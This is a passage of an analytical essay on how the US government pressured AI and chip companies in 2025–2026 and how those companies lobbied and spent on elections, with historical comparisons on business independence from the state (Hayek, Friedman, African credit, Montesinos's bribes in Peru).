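1. Does a general rule, written before the case arose, cover the decision?
2. Does a statute give the official this power?
3. Has the official published reasons?
4. Do other companies in the same position get the same treatment?
5. Can a court or another independent body review the decision before most of the harm is done?

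An honest decision can fail the test, since an official in an emergency may have to act before anyone has written a rule. Inspectors can also punish a critic and still pass most of the test, by enforcing a sensible rule much more eagerly against the critic than against others. The test is most useful for showing where an official could have used pressure without anyone being able to check.

### Nvidia's licences for China

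On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, the market it had designed the chip for. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months and met President Trump in the Oval Office in July. Within days, Nvidia said that the administration was changing course (The Telegraph India, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*). The government granted licences in August, on the understanding that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give it 15% of their revenue from these sales.

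Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of this 15% payment but had issued no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). It is unclear whether Nvidia ever paid. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in Nvidia's annual report, puts H20 revenue under the August licences at about $60 million, so the government's share would have been about $9 million.

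In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25%. This time officials created a legal mechanism. On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips imported into the United States but not intended for use there. He used Section 232, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, 2026). A day later, the Commerce Department published a rule that replaced its presumption against exporting such chips to China with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

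The two measures work together because an H200 made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing, where it incurs the tariff, before it can go to China. If customs valued the chip at $30,000, the tariff would be $7,500. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules this out (National Law Review, 2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. A 25% tariff on all of them would raise about $600 million, or roughly 0.01% of a year's federal receipts. The sum could be lower, because the customs value may be below the sale price and some of the chips may not have been H200s. It could be higher, because about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and Nvidia's sales figures may not include all of them. Even several times as much money would matter little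 to the Treasury, and the power to grant or refuse the licences matters much more than the revenue.

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court applied this clause to a harbour charge based on the value of cargo. It held that the government could charge exporters for services they used, but that this charge was a tax because it did not depend on how much they used the harbour. A charge set as a percentage of chip revenue looks similar. Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism* calls it an effective export tax that may well prove unconstitutional.

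The government could reply that Nvidia agreed to the 15% and that the 25% is a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. But Nvidia could not have exported the H20 without agreeing, and the H200s enter the country mainly because the export rule requires them to. The objection may never reach a court, because the company with the clearest right to sue also depends on the government for its next licence.

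The H20 bargain does badly on the test for coercion because it had no general rule or stated authority, and officials never explained how a payment answered the security concerns behind the April ban. The H200 arrangement does better because it has a statute and a published rule, and it applies the same terms to AMD's comparable chip. But Trump named the price more than a month before the rule existed, and officials still decide each application separately.

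Although the US government could sell permission to export Nvidia's H200 chips, it could not make China accept them. It approved 10 Chinese buyers, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports and encouraged companies to use Chinese processors. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

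On November 16, the United States also barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. China promised unspecified countermeasures. Nvidia said the next day that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, and gave no reason.

### Two AI models held back

An executive order of June 2, 2026, invited AI developers to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary. Under a clause quoted by Ropes & Gray (2026), it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

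Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The concern behind the letter was that researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, which could help attackers break into computer systems. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says there was public evidence of a security risk, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. One of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce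 had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that one possible government defence of the order is unconvincing. The defence is that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because a foreign laboratory could send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers. But the rules do not count it as an export when a company in the United States gives a foreigner software in the form that computers run, even though an expert could, with a lot of work, reconstruct the original code from it.

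Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other models had the same abilities, whether his department had tested them all by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. These questions cover most of the test for coercion (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The department withdrew the order on June 30, a week after one of Anthropic's customers sued. Most courts could not have decided a case in the 18 days the restrictions lasted, which was long enough to disrupt businesses that relied on the models.

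In the same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied. It planned to start with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), and released the model to a small group on June 26. OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and received the officials' comments. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

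After more testing and meetings with officials, OpenAI set the public release for July 9, a total delay of 13 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

The official was right about the executive order, but OpenAI's conduct suggests that its managers did not feel entirely free to refuse the limits. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company accepted them as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". A company sure that it could release the model whenever it liked would not have needed such a path. OpenAI had also seen from Anthropic's recent experience what might follow a refusal. But that experience cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because Axios's source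 said the company had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic.

A 13-day delay probably did OpenAI little harm. Businesses missing from the approved list had more reason to complain, because they could not use a tool that their competitors might already have. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report critics' concern that the process had no published criteria and no appeal. Because OpenAI had agreed to the staggered rollout, these businesses also had no order to challenge.

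### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports of his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of spying for China. Five days later, Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to reinstate him. Trump then publicly urged the company to take Huang back, and Vice President JD Vance pressed the case with the board over the following weekend, according to WSB Radio's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. The directors voted unanimously to reinstate him on November 23. Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

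Nvidia said that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had left the board confident that Huang posed no national security risk. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026) notes that the company did not name the officials. The directors had good reason to consult the government, because they could not judge a suspected espionage case without its help. They also had to consider shareholders, and Nvidia's shares rose more than 31% that day.

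But Trump and Vance went beyond answering a question about security and campaigned for a particular person to run a private company, although no general rule gives them a role in that choice. A week earlier, the government had issued the new rules on foreign data centres. The investment bank Jefferies thought these might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, although Kress expected no effect on total revenue. There is no public evidence that anyone offered to soften the rules in return for Huang's job, but the directors would have known without being told that the people asking for him controlled Nvidia's access to foreign markets.

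### A voluntary accord and an official inquiry

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls on powerful models, a company team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by independent directors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

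On December 3 the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to have a committee of independent directors review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

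The accord's text is public and its commitments are the same for every signatory, which makes it harder to use against one of them. But there is no statute or set penalty behind it, so the consequences of missing a deadline depend on how officials react. Nvidia needs export licences and SpaceX relies on government business, so neither can safely assume that a broken promise would go unpunished, but a company the president favours might ignore the accord without consequences.

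According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

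This inquiry meets more of the test's criteria than the other cases do. The statutory ban on unfair and deceptive practices covers businesses generally, rival developers received similar demands, and a company that refuses to comply can make its case to a judge before it has to hand anything over. The commission has said less about its reasons, but investigators often keep those private until they bring a case. An investigation can still be costly for a company that has done nothing wrong, and Anthropic has warned that this one could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. Trump also moved to dismiss both of the commission's Democratic members in March 2025, which makes it harder to assume that the commission chooses its targets independently of him.

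### Measuring what favour is worth

Fisman's *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001) used share prices to estimate how much political favour was worth to Indonesian companies. It compared the share prices of 79 companies during six episodes of rumours about President Suharto's health between 1995 and 1997. A Jakarta consultancy had rated how much each company depended on Suharto, on a scale from one to five.

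The gap between more and less dependent companies appeared in every episode and was wider when the rumours were more serious, which Fisman judged by how far the whole market fell. Investment bankers told him they expected the market to fall by about 20% if Suharto suddenly died. The pattern in the six episodes implied that, in a fall of that size, the most dependent companies would lose nearly a quarter of their value relative to the least dependent.

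This figure is much less certain than the direction of the effect. It extrapolates from a few modest falls to an event investors had not yet faced, and it relies on one consultancy's ratings. It also measures investors' beliefs and does not show whether connected companies were getting licences, contracts or cheap loans. Some of these companies may have lost value because investors expected the next president to punish Suharto's friends. Suharto had ruled for three decades with few checks on his power, so the same ties would probably be worth less in a country with independent courts.

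Reading Nvidia's 31% rise the same way would be a mistake, because investors learned that day that the president was on Huang's side and also got back a manager they admired. A study like Fisman's would have to compare chip companies with stronger and weaker ties to Trump on days when the only important news was about Trump.

### When officials need discretion

National security is the best argument for giving officials discretion. A developer may discover only weeks before release that a model is very good at breaking into computers, and a new federal rule can take months. Publishing the exact reason for an order could show attackers which weakness to exploit. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the June executive order covers, through a process that is classified for similar reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory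 Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Discretion can also help companies. Under the old presumption against exports, Nvidia would have had little chance of selling any H200s to China.

These are good reasons to let experts judge how dangerous a chip or model is, but not to let officials set a price for permission, because paying a 25% tariff on an H200 does not make it less useful to the Chinese army. In *Trump's Personal Investments and Government by Deal*, DeHaven (2026) argues that presidents should have much less power over individual companies, and that markets need general rules instead of "personalized bargains". His argument is strongest for deals like this one, where the official receives something in return.

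Officials can also act secretly and quickly while still facing some review. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, and the four members of Congress offered to discuss the Anthropic order in a classified meeting. An emergency order could expire after a month unless officials replaced it with a published rule. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use an existing category for newly controlled technology to publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know the limit.

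Commerce may have few other tools for now. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that the government may have to rely on private orders to single companies unless it is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI. If so, AI companies that lobby against such rules may increase their own exposure to letters like the one Anthropic received.

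## How AI companies gain influence over governments

AI companies that need licences, contracts and favourable laws have a strong reason to influence the people who decide on them, and several legal ways to try. Spending alone does not show that a company gained influence, because it can spend heavily and get nothing, or get what it wanted from an official who already agreed with it.

| What the company gives | What it can ask for | What would show that it got it |
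|---|---|---|
| Campaign money | Votes for or against a bill | Politicians change position after the money arrives, or after seeing a colleague attacked |
| Lobbying | New wording or an exemption | Drafts change as the company asked, with no better explanation |
| Jobs for officials, or its own staff for government posts | Inside knowledge and a sympathetic hearing | Decisions favour the employer over similar companies |
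| Technical expertise | Tests and definitions that suit its products | Rules repeat the company's claims without an independent check |
| A service the government relies on | Higher prices or lenient treatment | Officials drop a demand because they cannot replace the service |

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on US elections, led the AI industry's campaign spending. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules. The AI company Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's main group had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

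Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, the industry group, spent at least $54 million, and at least 41 of its 48 candidates won. Many of them held safe seats, so its higher win rate may overstate how much its spending changed the results.

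In the Transformer newsletter article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that the industry groups had done badly and the safety groups had done very well. Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it had entered that night, a Senate seat in South Carolina. Hashim also thought that AI had not decided most people's votes. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. The safety groups' candidates may therefore owe much of their success to a very good year for Democrats. An analysis by The Intercept, described in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October,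 so neither network can have decided many of November's results.

Industry and AI safety groups fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. The industry group Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and safety groups spent $19 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who then promised to pursue the same AI rules, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. The industry group's spending may not have caused the defeat, since Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor.

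Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who has watched $8 million of attacks on a colleague may decide not to write an AI bill. This influence would be hard to detect, because nobody keeps a record of the bills legislators decide not to write. It may have weakened since November. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry groups less.

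Money does not guarantee loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. But donors need fewer allies to block a law than to pass one, since a federal bill can fail in either house of Congress or be vetoed by the president.

### Lobbying and a gift

AI companies spend much less on lobbying than on elections. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, and each amount was a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the total at $7.5 million and said it had risen 61% in a year. Infobae attributes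 the gap to the companies' different accounting methods.

The three companies are catching up with older ones. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter on lobbying, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Anthropic's $2.11 million equalled about 16 minutes of its revenue that quarter, so spending is a poor measure of how much a company could gain from lobbying.

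Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that AI companies have lobbied as much for government support as against regulation. Their lobbying filings cover both kinds of request. Anthropic, for example, lobbied on export controls and on a bill that would make data-centre developers pay for their electricity.

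The H200 licences for China followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026. This sequence is consistent with successful lobbying, but the government also wanted its 25% of the sales, so the officials Huang lobbied may already have had a reason to agree.

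Senators have also questioned Huang's $25 million donation to President Trump's White House ballroom, according to Fakti.bg's *Democrats prepare an artificial intelligence plan*. The donation is twice what Nvidia reported spending on lobbying in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 combined, so lobbying totals can leave out the largest payments. There is no public evidence that Huang received anything in return.

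### Staff and expertise

The evidence on staff moving between AI companies and government is thinner. The best-known case is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes Michael Toscano, a conservative critic, calling Sacks "a representative of Big Tech". *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that executives at Sacks's firm are among the directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group. These ties could explain Sacks's opposition to many AI rules, but so could sincere belief. Stronger evidence would be decisions that helped the companies his firm had invested in more than they helped similar companies.

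Governments need people who understand AI, and most of those people work for AI companies. In December 2025 House Democrats set up a commission to "develop policy expertise in partnership" with the companies and others (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Each of the two campaign networks has supported one of its co-chairs. A Public First group spent more than $1.6 million helping Valerie Foushee win her primary (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Leading the Future's Democratic arm endorsed Josh Gottheimer but gave no money (The New Republic, *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*).

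The commission's members could ask university researchers for a second opinion, but researchers without enough compute may be unable to check companies' claims about their most advanced models (Marciniak, 2026, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*). An official investigating an accident might have to rely on information from the company that caused it.

### A hospital service that is hard to replace

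Suppose the health ministry pays Merrowby $100 million a year to transcribe doctors' notes in every public hospital. A rival offers an equally good service for $90 million. To switch, the ministry would have to transfer its data, test the new system on medical terms and retrain 40,000 doctors, which would cost $60 million and take a year to prepare. Over a four-year contract, the rival would save the ministry only $40 million, so the ministry stays with Merrowby. Merrowby could raise its price to $105 million before switching became worthwhile.

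A refusal to supply the service would cost the ministry far more. If Merrowby could leave on 30 days' notice, the hospitals would have no service for 11 months. If each doctor then spent an extra half-hour typing on each of 200 working days, the extra work would total 4 million hours, worth $320 million at $80 an hour. Merrowby would lose about $92 million in revenue. A minister drafting a rule that Merrowby disliked would know this even if Merrowby never threatened to leave.

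Merrowby would have its own reasons for caution, since other customers might leave a supplier that had abandoned hospitals, and the ministry could still delay its grid connection. A contract requiring a year's notice would remove most of the danger, as would keeping a second supplier ready. But the second supplier would have to be separate. Marciniak notes that competing models may all depend on the same cloud company, in which case both services could fail together.

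Some governments depend on a company for more than software. In June 2025, after Trump threatened SpaceX's government contracts, Elon Musk said the company would begin decommissioning Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. Each side could have seriously harmed the other, which may be why neither carried out its threat.

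### The fight over state AI laws

Much of the industry's lobbying has been about whether federal law should override state AI laws. Companies would prefer one set of rules to fifty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mainly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

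Congress has not agreed to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House a year later, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including safety incident reports. In November 2026 one of its authors published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws remain in force. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* calls a congressional override "far less likely" since the midterms.

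The industry's side has done better where the White House put pressure on states directly. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. The department and Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a version that a privacy group said removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

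An AI safety bill by Republican Doug Fiefia passed a Utah House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later, Fiefia unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

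The Utah letter is good evidence that the White House influenced a state legislature, but much weaker evidence that AI companies influenced the White House. The White House may have opposed the bill anyway because it believed that regulation would slow the United States in its competition with China.

### How two safety laws got weaker

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators weakened both laws after companies and trade groups objected.

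The best evidence comes from California. In a September 2025 analysis, the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the incidents that developers must report. A developer whose model was stolen, for instance, would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury. The committee listed the trade groups that opposed the bill or wanted changes, but did not say which group asked for which cut.

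New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model if their own tests showed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law dropped that ban, reduced the penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and copied much of California's text, as San Francisco Public Press found by comparing the two. Andrew Gounardes, who co-wrote the bill, said he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations.

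New York Governor Hochul had raised campaign money with the help of two opponents of the RAISE Act. But Bores, the bill's co-author, had co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for her, so donations alone cannot explain the result. Sources quoted in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* said Hochul's proposed changes went beyond what the local industry group, Tech:NYC, wanted.

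### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Sacks and others warn that the leading AI companies could use safety rules to hold back smaller competitors. If obeying a law costs every developer $5 million a year, the expense is trivial for Anthropic but takes a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million. Anthropic also stood to gain from SB 53, which it endorsed after spending $200,000 lobbying on the bill. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Backs SB 53* that Anthropic argued the law would require safeguards it already used and stop rivals from dropping theirs to gain an advantage.

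Most of the evidence suggests that the rules did not mainly protect established companies. If they had, most of those companies should have supported them and smaller ones should have objected. But Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly. Meta put $65 million into super PACs that largely support industry-friendly candidates in California and oppose AI rules it considers burdensome. In New York, 73 of the 79 letters sent to legislators supported the original RAISE Act, and some came from start-ups.

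The heaviest duties in both laws also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's legislators raised that threshold from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns, which exempted more small companies from the main rules. A $5 million cost would be less than 1% of revenue for any company above the threshold. Other laws could still keep newcomers out, for example by requiring every developer to hold a costly licence.

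The AI Now Institute worries about the opposite, that firms and the state are fusing. An article on its website argues that the federal government and the biggest AI companies have made exclusive purchasing and land deals that keep power among a few of them, and that OpenAI, Oracle and Meta want "long-term marriages" with the Trump administration. The Colorado lawsuits fit this view well, because the Justice Department and an AI company challenged the same law. But the administration also forced Anthropic to switch off two models, and Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposing sides in the midterms. The evidence suggests that some companies are closely allied with the administration, not that the state has merged with the whole industry.

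### Testing Zingales's loop on AI

Zingales's "Medici vicious circle" offers a way for either concern to become permanent. It has three links:

1. A company with market power has more money to spend on politics and more to lose from a change in the rules.
2. It turns that money into political influence.
3. It uses the influence to get rules that protect its market power, which brings in more money.

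AI companies' use of money to seek political influence is fairly well documented. Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's AI accelerators, increased its lobbying spending from $640,000 in 2024 to about $6 million in 2025. OpenAI also pays for lobbying, although it is making large losses. Investors' money can therefore fund lobbying before a company has any profits to protect.

California's record supports the second link, because an official document ties the cuts in SB 53 to the opposition's demands. The record cannot show how much the opponents' money mattered compared with their arguments, some of which may have been good.

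The third link has the least support. The cuts to SB 53 and the RAISE Act saved money for every large developer, but they spared smaller rivals too. Permission to sell H200s to China brought more revenue to Nvidia, which already dominated its market, but AMD could apply on the same terms. Tunisia's market-entry rules under Ben Ali are a better example because they kept competitors out, which neither state law does to new AI developers.

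## Whether independent business has restrained governments in the past

Private wealth can corrupt a government, but according to an older argument, it also protects people from government. People who depend on the state for their jobs, loans and printing presses risk losing them if they oppose it, so critics are safer when some of these are in private hands.

### The classical argument

The economist Friedrich Hayek made this case against central planning in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He argued that in a competitive society no single owner can decide another person's income, because a worker whose employer dislikes her opinions can look for a different employer. A state that owned everything would have a power over her that nobody had held before. Hayek therefore thought that private property protects even people who own none. In his example, a penniless member of a small religious minority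 would be freer if other members owned businesses and could employ him than if he held a nominal share in property owned by everyone. He opened a later chapter with Leon Trotsky's remark that "who does not obey shall not eat" where the state is the only employer.

Milton Friedman applied the argument to political campaigns in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Someone with an unpopular cause needs to persuade only a few rich people to fund it, and he noted that rich people had funded even communists. A publisher may print a book he hates if he thinks it will sell. In a passage reproduced in *Friedman on Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman wrote that competitive capitalism separates economic from political power, so that one can offset the other. He called capitalism necessary for political freedom but not sufficient, since fascist Italy and tsarist Russia had private enterprise without political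 freedom.

The sociologist Barrington Moore reached a related conclusion from the history of revolutions. He wrote in 1966, "No bourgeois, no democracy" (quoted in *Barrington Moore No Bourgeoisie No Democracy*). He meant an independent class of town dwellers, such as merchants and manufacturers, but he did not expect them to support democracy everywhere. Wikisum's *Social origins of dictatorship and democracy* lists his other conditions, including a balance between crown and landowners, and the absence of an alliance between landowners and business against peasants and workers. He associated that alliance with fascism.

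Hayek's and Friedman's argument has four premises:

1. People who oppose a government need an income, money for campaigns and a way to reach the public.
2. A government that controls all three can stop them.
3. If many private owners control them and decide independently, at least one will probably help.
4. That owner can help without being ruined.

It follows that dispersed private wealth helps an opposition to survive, and a government that faces an opposition has to be more careful.

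The third premise depends on the number of owners and their independence. Suppose a newspaper has exposed a minister and needs a printer, and each printer has a 10% chance of taking the job. If 20 printers decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With three printers, it is about 27%. If all 20 owe money to a state bank that would call in the loans of any printer that took the job, their number hardly helps.

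### Bank loans and opposition in Africa

The political scientist Leonardo Arriola tested whether state control of credit weakens opposition parties in sub-Saharan Africa, where sitting presidents or their chosen successors won 75% of presidential elections between 1990 and 2014. In *Financing Africa's democratic opposition*, Arriola (2014) argues that the opposition's failure to unite has more to do with a lack of money than with ethnic divisions, which many observers blame. A politician who has spent his own money building a following will rarely hand over those votes for a promise, so a candidate from another ethnic group has to pay him before the election. A president can take the money from the treasury, but a challenger has to ask businesspeople, who may refuse if the government controls their bank.

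In *Capital and Opposition in Africa*, Arriola used logistic regression to estimate how various factors changed the odds that opposition politicians would form a coalition across ethnic lines. He could not measure the independence of business directly, so he used the number of commercial banks and the amount of credit available to private companies. In elections from 1990 to 2005, these two measures predicted coalitions more consistently than electoral rules, the quality of democracy or ethnic divisions did.

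Cameroon and Kenya show how independent business might restrain a government. Cameroon's government had oil money and refused to reform its banks in the 1990s. Business credit fell sharply, companies stayed loyal to President Paul Biya, and his opponents remained divided. Kenya's government, under President Daniel arap Moi, was short of money and had to accept financial reforms. Credit grew, businesspeople began to fund the opposition, and a multiethnic coalition won the presidency in 2002.

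The main weakness of this evidence is the lack of accurate data on companies' gifts to parties, which Takai (2013) notes in a review of Arriola's book *Multiethnic Coalitions in Africa*. Kenya's shortage of public money may have helped the opposition in other ways, for example by leaving Moi with less to offer his rivals. A term limit also prevented Moi from standing in 2002.

Arriola also found that companies had less trouble with taxes and trade paperwork after an opposition coalition formed, even if the coalition lost. Presidents who fear defeat may try to win back the support of business. He leaves open whether poor voters gain anything.

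### What a spy chief paid for silence

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, bribed judges, politicians and television owners. He kept signed receipts and filmed many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what he paid between 1998 and 2000 to disable each check on the government.

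| Recipients | Usual monthly bribe | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | $5,000–$20,000 each | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000–$10,000 each | About $250,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000–$1.5 million for each of the three largest recipients | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because payment records are missing for 26 of them. But television clearly cost far more than the other two, at about 85% of the combined total.

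McMillan and Zoido explain the gap mainly by bargaining power. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed only ten more for a majority and could choose among 69 opposition members. He could easily replace a member who asked too much. He bought 17, of whom 12 changed parties and five stayed in theirs as informants. But he had to buy every popular television channel, because any one he missed could expose him on its own. Television viewers also knew that everyone else had seen the same thing, which matters because people are more willing to protest if they expect others to join them.

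McMillan and Zoido express this as V(M, J), the value to Montesinos of controlling the media and the judges. M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J works the same way for judges. They argue that V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0, meaning that bought judges made bought media more valuable but were worthless to him if the media were free to expose them.

The large bribes to television owners do not prove that television was the most important check, since a few thousand dollars would hardly have tempted a rich owner. McMillan and Zoido doubt that the owners' wealth explains the whole gap in bribes, because many owners were deep in debt and should have accepted less.

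Peru is also a difficult case for Hayek and Friedman. Six of the country's seven privately owned television channels made deals with Montesinos. Channel 2's contract let him review each day's news before it aired. Baruch Ivcher, the channel's previous majority owner, had broadcast reports on torture by the intelligence service and on Montesinos's income, and later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. In 1997 the government revoked Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship. The law barred foreigners from owning television channels, so a friendly judge gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos.

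The seventh channel, Channel N, was a small cable service with tens of thousands of viewers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially healthy newspaper that one family had controlled since 1898. On September 14, 2000, opposition congressman Fernando Olivera showed reporters a stolen tape of Montesinos paying a politician to change sides. Channel N aired it repeatedly. Montesinos ordered the other owners to play the story down, but they began airing the tape too, perhaps because many people had already heard about it. The government collapsed, and Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

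One independent owner was therefore enough, once someone had stolen the tape and an honest politician had made it public. But Channel N may have stayed independent partly because Montesinos underestimated it. He had dismissed *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies. If he had seen Channel N as a threat, he might have treated its owners as he had treated Ivcher.

### When business prefers the ruler

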